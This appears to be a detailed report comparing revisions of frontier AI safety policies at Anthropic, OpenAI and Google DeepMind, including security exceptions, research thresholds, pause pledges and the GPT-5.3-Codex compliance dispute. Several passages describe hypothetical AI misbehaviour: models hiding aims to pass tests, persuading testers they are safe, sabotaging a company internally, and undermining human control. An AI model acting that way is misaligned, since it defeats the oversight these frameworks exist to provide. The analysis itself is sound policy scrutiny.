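Anthropic's explanations also differ on when the promise ended. The spokesperson pointed to October 2024, while the changelog lists the decision under March 2025. A reader had already noticed a looser deadline in version 2.0, so Anthropic probably dropped the promise in two steps and announced only the second.

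Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson answered that Anthropic can't change the RSP whenever it likes, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely suggested that Anthropic clearly flag any change significant enough to need the Trust's approval. That test wouldn't separate large changes from small ones, because Anthropic consults the Trust on every change but doesn't need its approval for any.

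### Version 2.2 and the insider clause

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed a footnote listing the attackers that ASL-3 security doesn't have to stop. The footnote had explicitly listed only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version listed all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes any employee with access to "systems that process model weights".

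Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights. For automated research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

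Ryan Greenblatt, who had commented on the security standard in version 2.0, doubted that the change was small. Anthropic hadn't explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could use them. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

If so, the exception would also weaken the protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using their access, so Greenblatt was sceptical that Anthropic could be "highly protected" from such groups without meeting the old standard. He also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the standard no longer covers employees, that test is weaker evidence of whether the company meets the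 standard.

Greenblatt disagreed with both of Anthropic's reasons, more strongly with the second. A model stolen for its commercial value could spread widely and reach people who want weapons. A model that can replace a junior researcher could also speed up AI development for whoever stole it, including companies or states that take fewer precautions. ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, and he estimated that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until AI was making research about five times faster. He would have required ASL-4 security at the lower research threshold.

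Anthropic's second reason also fits badly with its own policy. The only fixed safeguard the policy required at the lower research threshold was the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic describes as protection against attempts to steal model weights. If theft hardly matters at that threshold, it is unclear why Anthropic chose that safeguard.

The timing also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic might already have been in breach of its policy. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it, and if its defences had met the old standard, it would have had little reason to lower the standard a week before the release. He also listed innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or that a late security assessment the policy didn't require might have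 exposed a problem. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right, which he considered a larger problem than the footnote.

Greenblatt did not think the lower standard made Opus 4 very dangerous. He was fairly sympathetic to the view that security matters less for the weapons threshold, and he thought most other companies had worse policies. Lovely still called the insider clause a more significant retreat than the one he had written about.

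This revision would score perfectly on Zhu's measure, because Anthropic published a redline, a changelog entry and a website notice, and stated the direction of the change and the reasons for it. "Quietly" is fair only in the sense that Anthropic drew little attention to the change. One reader looked through the updates page and still had to ask where the redline was. How much Anthropic weakened its security depends on how many employees have access, a number it has not published.

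### Whether a late change shows bias

One commenter on Greenblatt's post defended, in principle, lowering a standard at the last minute. The commenter argued that a company that starts with a poor understanding of a risk will learn more as the decision approaches, and may reasonably conclude that its earlier standard was too strict. So, on this view, even unbiased companies should sometimes loosen their policies just before those policies apply.

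The commenter accepted that biased companies would do the same and that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. He thought this was a reason to want something better than voluntary policies, but not to treat companies as if a stricter system were already in force. He saw the policies as valuable mainly for showing how a company is currently thinking, and thought they offered less assurance than people tend to suppose.

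Greenblatt replied that companies publish policies in large part so that people can criticise them before they matter. When a company changes its policy days before applying it, nobody has time to respond. He thought a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but that others should regard it as somewhat bad by default, especially if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had explained the change but not its timing.

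The commenter was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested that companies set a public comment period before a revision takes effect. One advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to judge the company's motives. Anthropic has not adopted it, and in version 3.4 promises only to publish a new version on or before its effective date.

Another commenter thought the episode confirmed that such policies are public relations, and that companies will rewrite them whenever they get in the way of a release. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic's employees don't see the RSP that way. But he mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, because its subjective requirements come down to what the company's leaders consider reasonable. He still hoped it would produce useful disclosures and help Anthropic resist investors who wanted it to spend less on safety.

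### Version 3.1

Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause. On its website, Anthropic called these two clarifications "minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

Of the 61 commitments in Zhu's full trace, Anthropic left 56 materially unchanged, weakened four, added one and strengthened none. The weakening share is therefore 100%, but four changes are too few to say much about a trend.

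The redline shows all five changes, but the website entry and the policy's changelog properly account for only three. Those three are presumably part of the reworded research threshold. The changelog lists the fourth, on staff feedback, without indicating which way the policy changed. In the current text, Anthropic promises to ask for this feedback and says it "may" use it to improve the report.

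The fifth change is missing from both prose accounts. An internal model belongs in a Risk Report if its risks significantly exceed those of certain other models, and Anthropic changed which models those are. The choice of comparison models can determine whether the public learns about a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

Zhu apparently treats the sentence about pausing as editorial, because it permits something that was already allowed. If so, Anthropic devoted one of the two items on its website to a sentence that changed no commitment, and left out two material changes. Anthropic also concedes in the changelog that the new research threshold "involves some substantive changes", but it played this down on the website.

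### The threshold for automated research

The wording of the research threshold matters more than that of most definitions because the threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable." Those models trigger Anthropic's promises to delay development and its automatic outside reviews, so raising the threshold makes both take effect later.

| RSP version | When a model crosses the threshold |
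|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Lower threshold: it can replace an entry-level researcher. Higher threshold: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one, or about a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute |
| 3.0 | It can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | As before, but Anthropic specifies that overall AI capabilities must advance twice as fast |
| 3.4 | It can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or the observed pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

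Anthropic removed the lower threshold in version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Readers of version 3.0 could take "two years of progress in one" to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. Research also depends on computing power and other inputs, so productivity could double without progress doubling. The clarified threshold is therefore harder to reach than some readers had thought.

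In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For the second, the pace of progress has to meet this condition:

observed or expected pace ≥ 2 × the faster of the normal pace and the best past pace

Anthropic bases both comparison figures on progress made without significant help from AI. The best past pace must have lasted at least three model generations, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

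As in the older definition, doubling the pace means squaring the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.4 mainly to settle how it applies when something other than AI slows progress. Suppose a chip shortage cut the gain that human researchers could achieve alone to threefold a year, and AI tools raised it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, because 3² is 9, but the field would be moving no faster than before the shortage. The threshold now requires an 81-fold gain, so Anthropic would say that its models had not crossed it.

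Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at its usual rate. The threshold is a sensible way to detect a runaway process that has begun, but it gives less warning of one that could begin soon. If the chip shortage ended, progress could speed up abruptly, and the models responsible would already be in use.

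Before this revision, METR had raised a related concern in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR argued that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research. Under the version 3.4 wording, some such acceleration would not count. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not done so.

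Anthropic may already have applied the definition. In November 2026, the Swedish news site Techkoll cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*). Techkoll also covered criticism from the Future of Life Institute about a race towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the research threshold was involved.

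### Versions 3.2 to 3.4

No outside reader appears to have published a clause-by-clause analysis of versions 3.2, 3.3 or 3.4. The closest is a passage headed "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal" in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report. He observes that Anthropic has replaced simple statements of its thresholds with more detailed ones. He also finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

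Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, appears to strengthen the framework. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised to brief the Trust regularly. The new power partly addresses Williams and Freund's worry that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work, although reviews the Trust requests can be private.

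In version 3.3, which followed on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered help for expert teams. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds, to develop and deploy a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. The threshold seems higher on this point, because replacing a scarce expert is harder than helping a team that has one. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

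Anthropic also "refined" the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports, again without saying whether they became stricter or looser. Under the current rules, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed.

In version 3.4, published on 8 July, Anthropic described its changes more precisely. Apart from the research threshold, there were four:

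| Change | Anthropic's explanation | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees receive unredacted Risk Reports; other regular staff receive lightly redacted ones | Some information is too sensitive to share across a growing company | Weaker |
| A report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication | Staff can be thorough without adding last-minute developments | Weaker |
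| Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version | Its previous report already did so | Stronger |
| Different outside reviewers may each read part of a report | A clarification | Arguably weaker |

The first change matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers is still a large number, but Anthropic doesn't say how it will choose them. Under the last change, no single reviewer has to see the whole argument, but at least one must see each part.

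Anthropic has also added some of this wording to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the framework's research threshold on 24 July 2026 to match RSP 3.4. It had already copied in the new weapons threshold in June. A small revision to the voluntary policy can therefore change a framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow.

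## OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework only once. On 15 April 2025, just before releasing its o3 model, it replaced the December 2023 Beta version with version 2. In the announcement, OpenAI promised "targeted improvements" and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

Outside readers were less positive. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but too vague to be much of a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, said it felt "on net like a step backwards". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu traced 41 commitments from the Beta version and found that OpenAI had weakened or removed 30, strengthened 2 and left 9 materially unchanged.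 OpenAI also added 10 new commitments. The weakening share, 30 of the 32 commitments that were weakened, removed or strengthened, is 94%, the highest of the eight revisions that came with an account.

AI Lab Watch's partial praise is compatible with Zhu's count because it mostly concerned OpenAI's additions, which the weakening share leaves out. AI Lab Watch also didn't much mind the removal of promises that OpenAI had never kept.

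| Change in version 2 | AI Lab Watch | Mowshowitz | In OpenAI's changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general promise to test fine-tuned versions | OpenAI had ignored the promise | – | Only as "more detail" on testing |
| Outside audits of results become optional outside testing | Weaker but more honest | Leaves OpenAI ways out | No |
| No promise of research and government access | – | – | No |
| Persuasion dropped | Seems right | "Definitely not okay" | Yes |
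| "Unknown unknowns" dropped as a category | Good; it never made sense | Wrong; the category was the point | No |
| Safeguards against misalignment in internal use | Much better, but poorly specified | Inadequate, and should cover more models | No |
| Marginal-risk clause | Good | Reasonable, but needs tighter wording | Yes |

### Tests of fine-tuned models

A company can find out the worst a model could do by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as base models. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI promises to test a model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might add "if the weights will be released".

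Adler complained that OpenAI had dropped this requirement without listing it among the changes. The closest of the twelve changelog items describes "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's capabilities. From that, a reader would know which section to check but wouldn't expect a requirement to be missing, so under Zhu's rules the change would probably count as partly announced.

The new rule makes some sense, because someone who can only send requests to a model can't retrain it. But someone who stole the weights could, and OpenAI uses the same evaluations to decide whether a model needs High-level security. Testing without fine-tuning could therefore understate the danger from theft, which that security is meant to prevent. The revision may have changed little in practice, since AI Lab Watch reports that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning part of its old promise.

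Zhu's example of a silent weakening is a footnote about models that OpenAI makes from one it has already tested. If the original was below the High threshold, a version that OpenAI has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained to imitate the original) will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This avoids a lot of repetitive testing, but OpenAI looks for an increase only if it already suspects one.

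OpenAI also dropped its evaluation schedule. In the Beta version, it promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under version 2, it tests models before deployment and chooses a checkpoint to test during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. The changelog has no entry for this change, and the announcement has a heading about "more frequent testing".

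### Audits and outside access

In the Beta version, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It sets similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards.

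AI Lab Watch called the new text "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Mowshowitz also preferred a document that openly commits OpenAI to little over one that falsely appears to commit it to more. But he pointed out that OpenAI could allow outside testing and still give testers very little time, as he said it had been doing recently.

The old and new clauses also cover different work. An auditor checks whether the company has reported its own results accurately, while an outside evaluator tests the model and produces separate results. In Version 2, OpenAI does not promise audits of its capability evaluations, though it still promises regular third-party audits of its security controls. The Beta promise was less firm than it sounds, because the Safety Advisory Group could decide how often audits took place, and OpenAI assumed in its worked examples that "qualified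 and effective auditors can be found".

The lost promise of research and government access is harder to classify. Zhu changed its code from "removed" to "weakened" after all three re-runs of the coding matched it to the clause on third-party evaluation. "Removed" seems at least as fair, since that clause covers evaluators OpenAI engages for a particular deployment and doesn't mention governments. OpenAI's changelog and announcement mention neither the access nor the audits.

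### Persuasion and autonomy

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the Beta version. A model would be rated Critical in persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category and said in the changelog that it would handle these risks through its Model Spec (its guide to how its models should behave), its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The press paid more attention to this change than to the others. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, put it in their headline.

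Under version 2, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz thought the last criterion was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion, and that it was a poor one because persuasion could be impossible to remedy if the people persuaded wouldn't want to undo it. He added that a model at the old Critical level could presumably persuade its testers that it wasn't dangerous.

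AI Lab Watch worried somewhat about models that deceive and manipulate, but much less about models that change people's opinions, which it took to be OpenAI's focus. Mowshowitz seems to have been thinking of a superhuman persuader, and AI Lab Watch mainly of political influence.

OpenAI also split up its model autonomy category. It still tracks AI self-improvement, but it moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication into new Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. Mowshowitz strongly disliked this because he thought both abilities were emerging quickly.

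The Critical threshold for self-improvement rose as well. In the Beta version, a model would cross it by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power a task needs. A model now has to either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that, at about four weeks per generation, OpenAI would be at least three generations further on before it could confirm that a model had met the second test. He accepted that OpenAI intends this test only as a backstop.

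The wording of Version 2 suggests that OpenAI weakened its biological and chemical thresholds, though Mowshowitz wrote that it had strengthened them. The Beta High level included any model that helped an expert develop a novel threat. Version 2 covers such help only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also removed the part of the Beta Critical level that covered models that let anyone create a known threat. A model therefore has to be more dangerous before it triggers safeguards, which is a weakening under Zhu's rules. Mowshowitz may have meant only that the definitions now make more sense, as he says in his next sentence.

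He considered the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged. However, one edit made the Critical threshold easier to reach:

| | A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws |
|---|---|
| Beta | "across all software projects" |
| Version 2 | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

Under both versions, a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-protected targets. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it cited the model's ability to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". Astra might not have met the first test as OpenAI originally wrote it, so this small, unadvertised strengthening may have had more effect than any other.

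### When OpenAI may release a High model

Under the Beta version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It would check this by repeating its capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

In the changelog, OpenAI calls its old method of scoring models with safeguards "flawed", and AI Lab Watch agrees. Such a model will usually refuse a plainly worded dangerous request, so it can score well even if it is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Version 2 instead calls for evidence about each safeguard, such as how long expert attackers need to defeat it.

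But AI Lab Watch also found that the new standard has almost no content, because any safety standard would require the risk to be sufficiently minimised. OpenAI lists types of evidence without specifying how strong the evidence must be. The old rule produced a rating on a four-level scale, which outsiders could at least compare with the published definitions. Under the new rule, an internal group makes the final judgement.

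Mowshowitz calls the change "a rather large retreat on the commitments" and, a few lines later, "not a functional change". He means that OpenAI could always release a dangerous model if safeguards brought the risk down. He objects mainly to the safeguards that the framework now spells out, which he doesn't think are good enough.

### Safeguards against misalignment

The Beta version had one sentence on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Before continuing with a Critical model, OpenAI would need "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. AI Lab Watch found this sentence "extremely frustrating". Taken literally, it required nearly everything one could want, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would get such evidence and, in AI Lab Watch's view, clearly wasn't taking the requirement seriously.

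Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI can meet the requirement by supporting one or more of five claims:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
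- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access it would need to cause the harm.

AI Lab Watch considered it a large improvement that the framework includes internal use, but was very concerned about the second and third claims. OpenAI proposes to support them partly with behavioural tests and the record of earlier models. A model that was hiding its aims could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after deployment. Mowshowitz asked why the requirement applies to only one category when OpenAI writes that several categories pose this kind of risk. A model with High capability in self-improvement needs only security controls.

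OpenAI did not mention these safeguards in its changelog or its announcement, although they are the addition AI Lab Watch valued most. The nearest changelog item refers only to "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". This omission counts against the theory that companies advertise new safeguards and keep quiet about losses.

OpenAI was sometimes quite frank about what the revision removed. In one changelog item, it wrote that it would "deprioritize" safety drills, which the Beta version had recommended at least once a year. Version 2 doesn't mention them elsewhere, so "drop" would have been more accurate. OpenAI was less open about governance. In the Beta version, the Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board, and the board would receive documentation without having to ask. Version 2 has no monthly report, and the board committee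 can "require reports" if it wants them. The changelog item on governance describes the advisory group's role without mentioning either change.

### The marginal-risk clause

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Zhu codes the clause as an announced weakening because both the changelog and the announcement describe it.

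Some press coverage treated the clause as leeway for OpenAI, but AI Lab Watch called it good. It didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a promise to say so publicly and share the evidence was better than nothing. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. AI Lab Watch also doubted that the framework was strong enough to constrain OpenAI, so it thought the exception didn't matter much.

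Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning too, with reservations. A company could use a reckless rival as an excuse even if the rival's model was much less capable, and two companies could each call the other reckless. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain what it had done. He also suggested that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's safeguards include all of the rival's.

These conditions may not cover every way OpenAI takes its rivals' conduct into account. A separate passage on whether safeguards are sufficient lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the evidence the Safety Advisory Group considers. That passage applies to ordinary decisions and doesn't require an announcement, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's model without formally adjusting its requirements or telling the public.

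### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In April 2025, AI Lab Watch said in footnotes that it was unclear when the misalignment safeguards applied. A model with High cybersecurity capability seemed to need them, but perhaps only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The question became practical in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

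OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project replied that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. According to Gallagher, OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the card that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy. The company said it had explained this in the system card, and that proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

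Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed with them. Four passages in version 2 bear on the question:

| Passage in version 2 | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards for High cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
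| Description of the risk, in the same row | Models could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Long-range autonomy, as a Research Category | A misalignment report is a "potential response" if the model is also High in a tracked category | OpenAI's, weakly |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one claim that can satisfy the standard | Either |

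The Midas Project's reading is better, because the column that lists the requirements contains no exception, and OpenAI could easily have written one. But calling the text "not ambiguous" goes too far, because AI Lab Watch had found the passages confusing ten months earlier, before anything depended on how they were read.

The appendix suggests that the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Even on The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model couldn't act autonomously, so the practical question was whether it had shown this. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

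OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two of GPT-5.3-Codex's capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but assumed that it was below the level of concern on autonomy, where the evidence was also indirect.

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" given how little the law requires. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

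OpenAI settled on the less binding interpretation of a commitment by adding an explanation to a system card. Comparing versions of the framework would miss this, because the text of version 2 stayed the same. Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues include system cards in their comparisons.

### Critical models and the changes since 2025

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code of practice. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation and loss of control, presumably because the European code requires signatories to assess them. Harmful manipulation is much like persuasion, so a similar risk is back in an OpenAI framework, though not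 in the Preparedness Framework, which has the High and Critical thresholds. Zhu did not check the new document for relocated commitments because it appeared thirteen months after version 2.

Version 2's treatment of Critical models is mostly a placeholder. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate and wanted any pause to come before a model reached the Critical threshold.

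OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring Astra for risky actions in all agentic uses, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra could go ahead because it met the new requirements, but many other workloads stayed paused.

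Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's partial pause falls short of that description but may comply with the text, because on 7 August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The required halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and version 2 doesn't indicate where OpenAI must publish them or who must agree that they are adequate. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing a standard, although another clause requires it to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

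When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it described the required safeguards in a blog post. It had said it expected to update the framework first, but it did not. "Expect" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, so this was a missed intention rather than a broken promise.

Some of the August measures go further than version 2. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity, use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other tool use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. None of these measures depends on whether a model has long-range autonomy, so the ambiguity in the GPT-5.3-Codex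 case no longer affects monitoring.

OpenAI has continued to set out its practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a developer should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

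If the next Preparedness Framework includes these practices, an analyst comparing it with version 2 will count them as additions or strengthenings, but one comparing it with the 2026 posts could find that some of the same commitments have weakened.

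## Google DeepMind's revisions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times, and outside analysts have studied the two later revisions, versions 3.0 and 3.1, much more closely than the first. By Zhu's count, most of version 3.0's changes to existing commitments weakened them, while most of version 3.1's strengthened them.

| Revision | Published comparisons | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict reading |
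|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0, February 2025 | Summaries only | – | – | – | – |
| 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | SaferAI's table of five changes; Zhu's trace | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | A GovAI commentary; Zhu's trace | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

### Version 2.0, which nobody traced

In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote that the first version contained no commitments and that DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He also complained that DeepMind hadn't connected its safeguards to test results.

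He does not appear to have published a similar review of version 2.0. The forum post *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) summarises that version and mentions its new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) also highlights this addition.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced three changes: the section on deceptive alignment, a recommended security level for each capability threshold, and a single procedure for deployment safeguards. Under that procedure, DeepMind argues in a safety case that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and an internal body must approve the safety case before general release. DeepMind justified using one procedure by saying that "all critical capabilities warrant this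 thorough mitigation process". These changes partly answered Stein-Perlman's complaint about unconnected safeguards.

Comparing Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) turns up other changes that the announcement left out:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Aims to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Intends to test its most powerful models "regularly" |
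| Safeguards not ready | "Would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | The response "may involve" a hold |
| Biological weapons | Separate thresholds for helping amateurs and experts | One threshold, for helping low-resourced actors, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Autonomy | A threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves | No threshold; a footnote refers readers mostly to the deceptive alignment section |
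| Fully automated AI research | At "a fraction of human labor costs" | At "a competitive cost" |
| Other companies' conduct | No condition | DeepMind's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones |

The change to fully automated research strengthens the framework by making the threshold easier to reach. The weapons threshold now covers more kinds of weapon but no longer has a separate test for helping experts. Most of the remaining changes loosen the framework.

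The most important revision is to the hold. Version 1.0 never committed DeepMind to an unconditional pause, because DeepMind could respond with more precise tests instead. But changing "would" to "may" was a clear weakening on Zhu's ladder, and DeepMind removed the sentence in version 3.0. These changes support the Future of Life Institute's complaint that DeepMind had weakened its pause pledge. Some of the idea remains in version 3.0. DeepMind still requires internal approval before external release and lists adequate security among its conditions for further development, although it decides for itself whether the security is adequate.

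### SaferAI's table and Zhu's codes

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers list five changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 and the criteria on which each lowered DeepMind's score. Zhu codes the same five as weakenings, but Zhu's published example for the capability thresholds covers only the AI research threshold.

| Change in version 3.0 | SaferAI criterion with a lower score | Zhu's category |
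|---|---|---|
| Less detail on monitoring after release | Monitoring whether safeguards work | Method |
| Safety cases "may be updated" | Monitoring whether safeguards work | Consequence |
| Less precise capability thresholds | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance | Trigger and threshold |
| Rivals' models count in deployment decisions | Risk tolerance | Consequence |
| Named councils become an "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge | Governance |

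The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhu took some of the examples used to calibrate the coding from SaferAI's tables. The two analyses therefore did not reach these five judgements independently, although Zhu checked each one against DeepMind's documents. The full trace also includes the gains, which SaferAI's table omits. Of the eight changes that DeepMind fully announced, three were strengthenings and five were additions.

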